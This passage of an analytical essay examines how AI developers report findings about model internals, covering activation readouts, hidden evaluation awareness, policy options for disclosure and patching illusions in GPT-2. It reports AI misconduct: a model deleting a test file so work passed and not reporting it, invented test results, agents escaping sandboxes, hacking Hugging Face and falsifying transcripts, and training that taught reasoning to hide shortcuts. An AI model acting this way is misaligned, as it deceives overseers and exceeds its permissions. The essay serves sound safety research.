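3. The training program measures the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*.
4. It adjusts the rebuilding model to reduce that distance, and it makes the describing model more likely to write texts that lead to small distances.

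Nobody supplies a correct description at any point, because nobody has one. A standard way to express how well the rebuilding works is the share of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*) / (average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. A rebuilding model that ignored the text and always produced the mean activation would score 0.

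The score applies to the whole description, so it can be high even when one sentence is false. Suppose always guessing the mean gives an error of 100. The rebuilding model reduces the error to 25, a score of 0.75, using the text "code for a browser game, followed by a summary of test results". The describing model then adds "the model never ran the tests". If this sentence doesn't change the reconstruction, the score remains 0.75 whether the sentence is true or false. If it helps a little, the error might fall to 24 and the score rise to 0.76. The part that matters most to a safety researcher may therefore barely affect the score.

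A false sentence can even improve the score. Suppose descriptions containing "the model never ran the tests" usually came from sessions without tools for running code. The rebuilding model could learn to treat the sentence as a sign that those tools were missing. The sentence would then help it rebuild activations from every session without them, including one where the user had run the tests and pasted in the results.

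The describing model is itself a capable language model, so it can also add its own inferences to a description. For example, it might decode from an activation that the session has no tools and that the current passage reports test results, then infer that the results are invented. If the model under study had never combined those two facts, the description would be correct about the session but wrong about the model's internal state.

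Anthropic acknowledges in the April card that readouts can be wrong in their details, but it regards a concept that appears consistently, especially at several tokens, as solid evidence that the activations represent it. Repetition makes a random error less likely but protects less against a systematic one, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and the same model describes the activations at all of them.

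### How often Mythos Preview suspected a test

The April card uses these readouts to estimate unverbalized evaluation awareness in the behavioural audit, meaning that the audited model suspected a test without saying so. Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario or instructions mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then applied the describing model to the punctuation mark that opens each of the audited model's turns, where that model often stores information about its coming reply. Another AI model graded the descriptions for signs of suspicion.

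On this measure, 83.0% of turns showed no awareness of a test, spoken or unspoken, and 9.4% were ambiguous. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unspoken. The card also reports that 28.7% of whole conversations contained some unspoken awareness. Most complete audit transcripts, each of which can include many conversations, had at least one sign of awareness, though open discussion of evaluation later in a transcript may have inflated this share.

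These figures differ mainly because longer text has more chances to contain a sign of awareness. If 7.6% of turns showed awareness independently, about 27% of four-turn conversations would include at least one such turn (1 − 0.924⁴ ≈ 0.27). "About 8%" and "about 29%" are both fair summaries of the card if each is given with its unit.

The researchers applied the same measure to 465 transcripts of coding work inside the company, containing about 2,700 model turns. Only seven turns, about 0.3%, showed hidden awareness of being tested. This control suggests that the tool doesn't flag turns indiscriminately. But the coding sessions differ from the audits in subject, not just in being real. Anthropic acknowledges that false positives could be more common in real situations with higher stakes, such as a user in crisis. A fairer control would use real conversations on the same subjects as the audits.

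The company also built a vector for evaluation awareness from contrasting prompts. The vector's results were noisy and correlated only weakly with those from the readouts. The card presents four examples in which both methods detected awareness. In one, the model refuses to help buy enriched uranium and discusses nuclear proliferation as a real danger, while the readouts describe a safety evaluation. Agreement makes such examples more believable, but readers who see only these four could easily overestimate how often the methods agree.

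As in February, the researchers used steering to suppress signs of a test, this time with three new vectors for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. Misconduct again rose moderately, mostly as help with misuse, but stayed below the levels of unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The graders rated no transcript above 4 out of 10 for deception. This repeats the main pattern from February in another model, although the same company ran both experiments with closely related methods.

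The card also describes hidden reasoning about graders during training. In one case, the model had instructions to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not report the deletion. References to a grader appeared in the readouts at about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. They were inclined to trust the readouts and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned one. However, the task's instructions said that most of the reward came from passing tests, so the describing model could have inferred a grader from them. Anthropic states that it did not test whether the apparent awareness affected the model's behavior.

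### Ten patterns in Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

By September, Anthropic had given the readout tool to an AI investigator, a version of Claude that reads a transcript, inspects the activations with an NLA, and looks for places where they differ from what the model wrote or go beyond what its behaviour shows. The company had used the same process for its July card on Claude Opus 5. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, with a five-point rating of how much each readout revealed about the model's motives, and people reviewed the results.

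The card lists ten patterns:

| Pattern | What the model does | What the readout suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed caveat | Leaves a caveat out of its answer | The caveat matters |
| Failed refusal test | Complies with a request | The setting is fake and tests whether it refuses |
| Failed evaluation | Takes an unauthorised action | The setting is fake and offers an opening for the action |
| Silent test awareness | Behaves well and never mentions a test | It is in an evaluation |
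| Hidden grader | Acts as if someone were checking its work | A grader is scoring it |
| Early decision | Reasons at length about a harmful action | It decided before it started reasoning |
| Scripted introspection | Describes its own inner states | The description is a rehearsed performance |
| Imagined approval | Takes a major action that the user did not request | The user approved it |
| Known fabrication | Makes something up | The content is invented |
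| Known wrongdoing | Breaks a rule and describes this as routine | The action is wrong or against the rules |

Such distinctions could help a developer. A model that deletes a database because it wrongly represents the user as having approved the deletion needs better tracking of permissions. The transcript might look similar if the model had deleted the database while representing the deletion as forbidden, but the problem would be different.

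Some of the patterns are also much stronger claims than others. "Early decision" is a claim about both timing and cause, because it implies that the written reasoning did not determine the action. To test it, researchers could have the model rewrite its reasoning many times from the same starting point and count how often it still takes the action. They could also steer the model against the apparent decision. The card reports neither experiment, and its analysis of internals includes no interventions.

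One of the two worked examples comes from a simulated conversation that spans many months. A user had become heavily dependent on the model, which declined to make major life decisions for them and kept directing them to friends, family and a therapist. Neither the prompts nor the model's replies mentioned graders, but the readouts included phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". The conversation was an artificial test, but the describing model may have recognised signs of this by itself, so the accurate readout does not establish that the model under study represented the conversation as a test. Much later, the model under study briefly considered in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a roleplay or a test of consistency, which makes some awareness more plausible by that point.

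The other example is the invented test result from the coding session, in which the model had no means of running code. The readouts at the false claim included "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript already shows that the result was invented. The further claim, based on the readout, is that the model represented the result as invented while writing it, which would distinguish a knowing falsehood from a careless one. To support this, researchers could compare the readouts for the same sentence in a session where the model had run the code. If references to fabrication disappeared there, the difference between the sessions could still be due to the missing tools. A third session, in which the model had the tools but did not use them, would help to rule this out.

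Anthropic concludes that the ten patterns resemble what it saw in earlier models and that none indicates a significant misalignment concern. It does not state how many transcripts showed each pattern. The company's behavioural monitoring had already flagged all the transcripts as concerning, so exact counts would not show how often the patterns occur in ordinary use. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. Later training may have weakened or strengthened these patterns, but the card does not compare the snapshot with later versions.

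### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released the next version on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The accompanying card again includes an analysis of internals, which Mowshowitz places in section 6.6.1, the same position as in September. His outline then lists a new evaluation of "goal-guarding", or whether a model tries to protect its goals from training, and cases in which the model openly mentions a grader.

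### Other companies

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, has compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not the models themselves. This is broader than asking whether a card contains findings about internal mechanisms. A card can be transparent about behavioural tests without mentioning internals, or describe internals at length in a way that nobody else can check.

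Anthropic's practice does not indicate what OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or the main Chinese open-weight developers report about their models' internals. A company whose model card contains no findings about internals may still have studied them and kept the results private or published them in a separate paper. The omission matters less for an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or OpenAI's GPT-OSS, because outsiders can examine its internals themselves. For a closed model, the company's document may be the only source.

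### What an outside reader lacks

The three Anthropic cards from February, April and September differ in what they examined and how:

| Card | Version of the model | Text examined | Changes to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, plus several training snapshots | Safety tests and training problems | Steering against signs of a test |
| Mythos Preview | Various early versions | Training transcripts, coding sessions inside the company, behavioural audits | Steering with emotions, traits, SAE features and signs of a test |
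| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | One early snapshot | Transcripts already flagged as concerning | None reported |

The biggest obstacle for outside readers checking these findings is usually that the version studied may differ from the one released. Anthropic cautions that the April findings may not fully represent the final model, and it did not see the cover-up behaviour in the final version. A partner with access to Mythos Preview who failed to reproduce a cover-up would not have refuted the finding, because the partner would have tested a different set of weights.

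Readers also lack the tools used in the work. The cards describe how the company built its SAE, vectors and readouts, and someone with an open-weight model could follow the same general method. But a vector or an SAE works only with activations from the model it was built on, or from a very similar one. To repeat the work on Claude, an outsider would need the right snapshot and either the trained tools or enough white-box access to build new ones. A newly trained NLA might also describe the same activation differently.

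Most of the underlying text is missing as well. Anthropic says its examples of flagged training transcripts are a few among many. The figures show excerpts, with readouts at selected tokens. Readers can't see the tool's output at the other tokens, or how often the output mentioned fabrication when the model was telling the truth. Without that false-alarm rate, it is hard to judge how much evidence even a striking readout provides.

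AI models also make many of the judgements behind the published results. In April, they removed unsuitable transcripts, graded the readouts and grouped the flagged episodes. In September, versions of Claude conducted the investigation and sorted the findings before people reviewed them. Human reviewers may correct cases that reach them in which the investigator wrongly reported a hidden motive, but they won't see what it missed. The September card doesn't report how the investigator performed on transcripts for which researchers already knew the right answer, so readers can't estimate either kind of error.

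## Arguments for and against publishing these findings at release

Outsiders can check very little of what Anthropic reports about its models' internals, so a sceptic might ask the company to keep such findings in research papers. The case for putting them in release documents rests on four premises:

1. Behavioural tests leave important questions about a model open.
2. A model's internals carry information on those questions that its behaviour does not.
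3. Regulators, customers and researchers can use that information.
4. Publishing it does more good than sharing it privately.

The case for publication depends on all four claims. Someone who accepts the first two but doubts the third can support interpretability research and still see no reason to put its results in a system card. Someone who doubts only the fourth might prefer that companies send the findings to a regulator.

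### What behavioural tests leave open

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the general argument for the first premise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that a model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence when testers are looking for deception.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) gives an example from later that year. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This shows that the 0% was not proof of good behaviour, although the 8% may not reflect how the model treats customers, because steering can change more than awareness.

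Developers also read a model's written reasoning, which counts as behaviour because it is output. This evidence may be getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this very well, which nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet.

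Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark when they got out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and hacked into Hugging Face. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. METR could not query the main model after the incident, and Henry found no instances of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report.

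However, OpenAI states that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company was not using that monitor at the time. The incident therefore does not show that behavioural monitoring fails, and critics of the first premise can reply that developers should first fully use their existing behavioural methods. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, lists several in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Testers can edit a model's reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it is not in a test. They can also question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies, or set traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions.

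All these methods rely on what the model writes or does, which companies train heavily. A commenter on Nanda's post argues that companies put far more care into making a product sound friendly than researchers put into their experimental models. Methods that work on the experimental models may therefore fail on the product. Better behavioural tests would leave fewer questions unanswered, but the Sonnet 4.5 result and the trend in written reasoning both support the first premise.

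### Whether internals fill the gap

Anthropic tested the second premise in an auditing game in 2025. As Amodei describes it, one team deliberately gave a model a problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and several other teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with interpretability tools. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research summary, adds that the team with only a customer's access failed. Another team succeeded without SAE features, using the training data and unrestricted sampling. It wrote the opening of a "hidden scratchpad" into the model's reply and let the model continue, which revealed the hidden objective.

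Examining the model's internals was therefore one way to find the problem. The other way required training data, which companies rarely give to outsiders. In a later, broadly similar benchmark, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI investigators with an NLA outperformed the baselines and could succeed without training data. Both experiments used planted problems, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

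The best-known evidence against the second premise comes from Google DeepMind. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on an open-weight Gemma model's activations for about 4,000 prompts, then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with new jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

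An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. This score is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector that used one SAE feature could not even fit the training prompts. Detectors that used about 20 features fitted the training prompts well but did clearly worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

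Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. The score dropped by less than 0.003 on familiar test prompts. On the new prompts, it dropped by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the fine-tuned one. The original probe ranked about 1 pair in 1,000 wrongly, and the larger drops raise that to between 40 and 50. The SAE kept most of the useful information, but what it lost mattered more on unfamiliar prompts, where a safety monitor is most needed.

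The team did find one good use for SAEs. A feature for question marks helped them notice that all the questions in an early version of the data were harmless, so a detector could have done well just by recognising questions. They fixed this before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such flaws about as well without SAEs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority and suspected that the field had invested too much in it.

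These results count against SAEs more than against the second premise, because a linear probe also reads activations and was almost perfect. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called probes a "really boring technique" that works. But the probe's success doesn't establish the premise either, because the harmful intent was in the prompt, where a person or another AI model could have found it without access to internals. The best evidence for the premise comes from cases like Sonnet 4.5, where behaviour suggested one conclusion and changing the internals suggested another.

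### How reliable interpretability can become

Amodei hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of detecting many kinds of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In 2025 he bet "strongly" that the field would achieve this within 5 to 10 years, and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean the company had found at most about 3%.

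Nanda does not expect current research, in interpretability or any other area, to produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. He tentatively suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He used to think interpretability was a realistic path to such safeguards. He now objects that the usual argument for it, that a deceptive model can fake its behaviour much more easily than its internal processes, holds interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. Models store many concepts in overlapping directions, interpretability tools introduce their own errors, and a search that finds no deception may have missed it.

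Nanda originally presented his post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception. He later edited it because, on closer reading, Amodei had not explicitly claimed this. Both want more safety work that uses interpretability, and they disagree mainly about how much to rely on it.

Nanda's recommendation to use a portfolio of imperfect methods is compatible with publishing internal findings. Suppose a behavioural audit misses a certain problem 30% of the time and an internal search misses it 50% of the time. If the misses are independent, both methods miss it only 15% of the time. If the internal search catches it only when the audit does too, the combined failure rate stays at 30%. An internal finding can therefore be valuable without being highly reliable, if its errors differ from those of the behavioural tests.

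Since these pieces appeared, the major research teams have moved towards Nanda's position. In December 2025, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could test. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey says it had mainly pursued a full understanding of how models work. It now focuses more on research that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of bad behaviour.

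Events have strengthened Amodei's argument that interpretability is urgent. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world situations, but by the end of 2026, according to Lindsey, Claude and other models had attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Nanda had considered an alternative, monitoring models' written reasoning, an easier gain than interpretability, partly because he thought models would have to write out intermediate steps on their hardest tasks. The results for Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that developers can rely on such monitoring less than before.

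No company has a reliable scan yet. Lindsey still considers it urgent to improve and evaluate methods that read activations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. For now, a release document can report particular findings but can't rule out other problems in the model.

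### Whether readers can use the findings

The evidence for the third premise is strongest for researchers. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team used Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 as a case study for its own change of direction, noting that simple steering had worked better in that work than more complex methods. A competitor had learned about both the problem and the tool, much as Amodei had hoped when he argued that disclosure would let companies learn from one another.

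The benefit to customers is less certain. Amodei points out that the law requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions, so they cannot use a model whose reasons nobody can see. But a general finding in a system card would not explain why a particular applicant was turned down. A specific warning would be more useful to customers. For example, a company might require written confirmation before its coding agent deletes any file after reading that the model sometimes represents users as having approved actions they never requested. The company could take the same precaution after reading a behavioural report of unauthorised deletions, although the internal finding would help the developer choose a fix.

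Events in the summer of 2026 are a reason to doubt that warnings in system cards change much. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discusses several incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. It blames poor operational security and two alignment problems, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It notes that earlier system cards had described both problems. Even so, one incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute, which is among the most expert readers of these cards. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for the test.

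A defender of publication can answer that the earlier warnings still made Anthropic more accountable, because anyone can now see that the company knew about the two problems before the incidents. Findings from the time of release might also help later investigations. If a model deletes a database and an internal signal is high just before the deletion, investigators need to know how often that signal is high in ordinary work. Lindsey reports a growing need for such investigations and for clear public explanations of what caused a model's misconduct.

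### Trade secrets, costs and boilerplate

Even useful findings might do more good unpublished, and companies have commercial reasons to keep them secret. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a "unique advantage" by using interpretability in industries where explanations are especially valuable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

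How much a finding reveals to competitors depends on what the company publishes with it. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from the statement that a model represented a test result as invented, but could learn much more from a trained SAE or the text of the training transcripts. Explanations that trace a behaviour to its source are difficult to publish because they may expose training data or how the company rewards its models. An entry on internals could exempt proprietary techniques from disclosure, as the original proposal for model cards did. But outsiders often need the proprietary tools and data to check a claim, so trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to verification than to publication.

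Publishing exactly which components make an open-weight model refuse dangerous requests would also create a security risk, because someone could use that information to disable those components. The risk is smaller for a closed model, because customers cannot change its internals.

Cost would be a serious problem if a rule applied to every developer on platforms such as Hugging Face, where even ordinary model cards are often incomplete. A student who fine-tunes a small model can't be expected to train an NLA for it. Small developers could use some methods, though. Smith and colleagues describe linear probes as cheap, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and trained NLAs for popular open models. A small developer would still have to check that a released NLA works on a fine-tuned version of the model.

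Developers of open-weight models can argue that releasing the weights already contributes more than any written entry could, since outsiders can examine the models themselves. But developers cannot recall the weights if someone finds a dangerous mechanism a month later, so large open-weight developers have a reason to look for such mechanisms before release, even if outsiders will look afterwards.

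A legal duty to publish could also produce boilerplate. A company could satisfy a vague rule with a sentence such as "we examined the model's internals and found no significant concerns", and copy it into every later model card. This would be worse than a blank entry, because some readers would find it reassuring. A rule requiring developers to state which snapshot they examined, on what text and with which tool would make empty answers harder to write and much easier to recognise.

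### When a published measure becomes a training target

Once readers compare models by an internal measure, developers have a reason to improve the number, whether or not the model gets better. Google's experience with written reasoning shows how this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally extended a penalty for taking shortcuts so that it also covered the model's reasoning.

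Cheng quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run in which a penalty could affect the model's reasoning. Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46. A developer who tracked only the words would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

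Checks on a model's internals could fail in a similar way. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe for deception gives a high score. Training could lower the score by making the model deceive less, or by storing the same information in a direction that the probe does not measure. The score would look the same either way. The training pressure could also be stronger than in Google's run. A penalty on text gives the training program only a measure of how badly an answer did, whereas a probe's formula lets it calculate exactly how to change each number in the activation to lower the score.

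But Google's penalty acted directly on the model during training. Publishing a measure has this effect only if the developer then trains on it or chooses the snapshot with the best score, and choosing among ten snapshots puts much less pressure on the model than thousands of training steps. A company can also use such measures without training on them, as Anthropic did when it kept its SAE feature values out of training for Mythos Preview.

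Researchers also have a better chance of noticing evasion in activations than in text. After training, they can fit a new probe for the same concept. If the new probe finds the information and the old one doesn't, training has probably moved the information rather than removed it. The new probe could fail too, but any information the model uses must be somewhere in its activations. A transcript allows no comparable check, because it doesn't include what the model left unwritten.

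Publication could also teach future models how developers monitor them. The agents in the OpenAI incident tried to falsify their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them, although Henry notes that no such scorer existed. It is much less clear whether a model could deliberately change its own activations to fool a probe. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the finding but withholding the exact probe and at least one other test, though that would make the finding harder for outsiders to check.

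The analogy with Google's run is therefore a good reason not to train on a published measure or turn it into a score that customers or regulators use to rank models, but it is a much weaker reason to keep a finding about a particular behaviour secret.

### Four policies

Under the "no entry" option, developers would report findings about internals only in research papers, or not at all. This is the natural choice for anyone who rejects the second or third premise, and it avoids falsely reassuring readers. But Anthropic already uses these findings to assess how well aligned a model is. If its cards omitted them, readers would see the company's conclusion without some of the evidence for it.

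A voluntary entry would let each developer decide what to report. This suits a young field, since Anthropic's methods changed several times in 2026 and a fixed form might have locked in the tools from February. But a company can publish an analysis of internals when the results look good and leave one out of the next card, and readers can't tell whether it found something bad or didn't look.

A mandatory entry would require developers to answer a short set of questions about a model's internals, with "unknown" allowed as an answer, but would not require them to run any particular test. Amodei argued in 2025 that it made no sense to require an "AI MRI" because it was not clear what a law should ask companies to do. That objection is much weaker against a requirement to state what a company did and found. He favoured requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they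 use interpretability to test models before release. A mandatory entry would go further by also covering results.

A policy of publishing findings at release could discourage companies from examining their models. A developer that examines its model might have to publish something embarrassing, which it could avoid by not examining the model and writing "unknown" on the form. The form should therefore separate "not examined" from "examined, with no clear result". Customers and journalists could then question a large company that kept writing "not examined", although this would not force the company to examine its models.

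Developers could file the findings confidentially with a regulator, which could also receive the transcripts, tools and failed experiments that companies would never publish. This protects trade secrets and keeps details of the tests away from competitors and out of future training data. It works only if the regulator has the authority to ask for more evidence and staff who can judge it. But academics could not test the claims, and competitors could not learn from them as Nanda's team learned from the Sonnet 4.5 result.

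The evidence so far best supports combining the last two policies for large developers of closed models. Behavioural tests leave gaps that examining a model's internals has sometimes helped to fill, so it is reasonable to require these developers to disclose what they examined. However, no method is reliable enough to justify requiring a scan or setting a pass mark. A short public entry could give the finding, the model version and the method, while a confidential filing could hold material that would expose trade secrets or weaken the tests if published. Entries could remain voluntary for small developers, because a requirement would burden them most.

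## Why the same evidence can fit several mechanisms

Readers can learn what a company did from a public entry that gives the finding, the model version and the method. The company may still have named the wrong mechanism, because a different cause can produce exactly the result it predicted.

When several mechanisms fit the same evidence, statisticians call this a problem of identification. An experiment identifies a mechanism if, under certain assumptions, no other mechanism would have produced the same result. One such assumption is that a patch does not switch on a part of the model that is normally inactive.

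In the worked example with two components, patching A restores 3.0 of the 4.0 points whether A's activation carries the repeated name, "Tom", or only its position. Repeating the experiment would give the same result, so it couldn't show which explanation is right. A researcher could test this by taking A's activation from "Lucy and Mark went to the shop, and Mark gave the bag to", where the second name is again the repeated one, and patching it into the same corrupted run. If A carries the position, the model should still prefer Anna to Tom, but if A carries the name, the patch brings in "Mark", which favours neither Anna nor Tom.

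Repeating an experiment will show whether its result changes from one attempt to the next, but it can't show that the explanation of a stable result is wrong.

### A misleading patch in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues presented their circuit in GPT-2 small at a conference in 2023. Earlier heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 then write a signal at the last word. This signal is mostly about position and amounts to "ignore the second name". Heads in layers 9 to 11 read it, shift attention to the other name and copy that name to the output. The main evidence for the circuit was its faithfulness score of 87%.

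Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used this circuit to examine a more precise kind of patching. It replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction *v*, which has length 1. If *h* is the activation in the run the researcher is changing and *h*′ is the activation from the other run, the patched activation is:

*h* + (*v* · *h*′ − *v* · *h*)*v*

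An optimisation program can search for the *v* whose patch best produces the expected change in the model's answer, but it may find a direction the model does not normally use.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input *x*. The network computes three internal numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus the third, which equals *x*. Only the third number carries the input to the output, because the first is multiplied by 0 and the second is always 0 in normal runs. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in the value along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run with input 5. The internal numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run with input 5, even though the third number hasn't changed.

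Something similar happened in GPT-2 small. Besides attention heads, each layer has an MLP, which processes every token separately. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers per token and compresses them into 768, so many directions in its activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues searched for the position signal in the MLP of layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. They measured what percentage of the gap between the two names' scores each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100%, the model on average scores the wrong name higher.

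| Part replaced | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the portion of it that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the patch lost most of its effect when the portion that cannot affect later layers was removed, and replacing the whole activation slightly widened the gap. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a pathway instead of finding an existing one. They acknowledge that the MLP might instead carry two position signals that normally cancel out, but consider this less likely, partly because they found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The misleading direction also worked on sentences with new names, objects and wording, so its effect was not limited to the examples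 used to find it.

None of this refutes the proposed circuit. Makelov and colleagues use it to judge which direction is genuine, and the direction they found in the residual stream fits it well.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which they had helped develop, and reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so even a genuine direction can have an unreadable portion. Wu and colleagues apply Makelov and colleagues' test to the third number in the tiny network, which both groups agree carries the input. Patching along that number from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5, but patching along only its readable portion gives 1.8, so the test rejects a genuine direction.

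However, the 1.8 depends on a technical choice. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1. Stretching the readable portion to that length gives 5 again, but the misleading direction then also gives 5. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network under either choice, which partly supports Wu and colleagues' complaint.

Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases and interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider a shift of about half the gap important for a single component, because several components usually contribute to the same signal. On a sentence with the average gap, a 46.7% reduction would lower the odds for the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. That is a large effect for one direction in an MLP that seems to contribute almost nothing as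 a whole.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patches in the residual stream changed the answer as expected in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for patches in the MLP. They also found that two heads in layer 8 that Wang and colleagues had linked to the position signal reached less than 20% together, and that recovering the full signal required the layer's other heads. The circuit may therefore include the main contributors but not all of them.

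### Counting the explanations of a small network

Nobody can list every possible circuit in GPT-2 small. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could list them all. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computes whether exactly one input is true.

In one study, researchers ran each possible circuit in a neural network by itself, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. For each of these, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

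They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for the task. They looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results, and checked whether changing those neurons always had the effect expected under that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different choices of neurons across the two.

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

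The circuit counts probably exaggerate the problem. Two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count separately, and each only had to reproduce the outputs on its own. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used would probably reject some of them. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed a test based on interventions and belong to two different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ from these toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

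### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Matching an algorithm to a network in this way is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for interpretability and a way to avoid "just-so" stories about models. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then swaps one variable between two runs, translates the result back into an activation, and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange accuracy.

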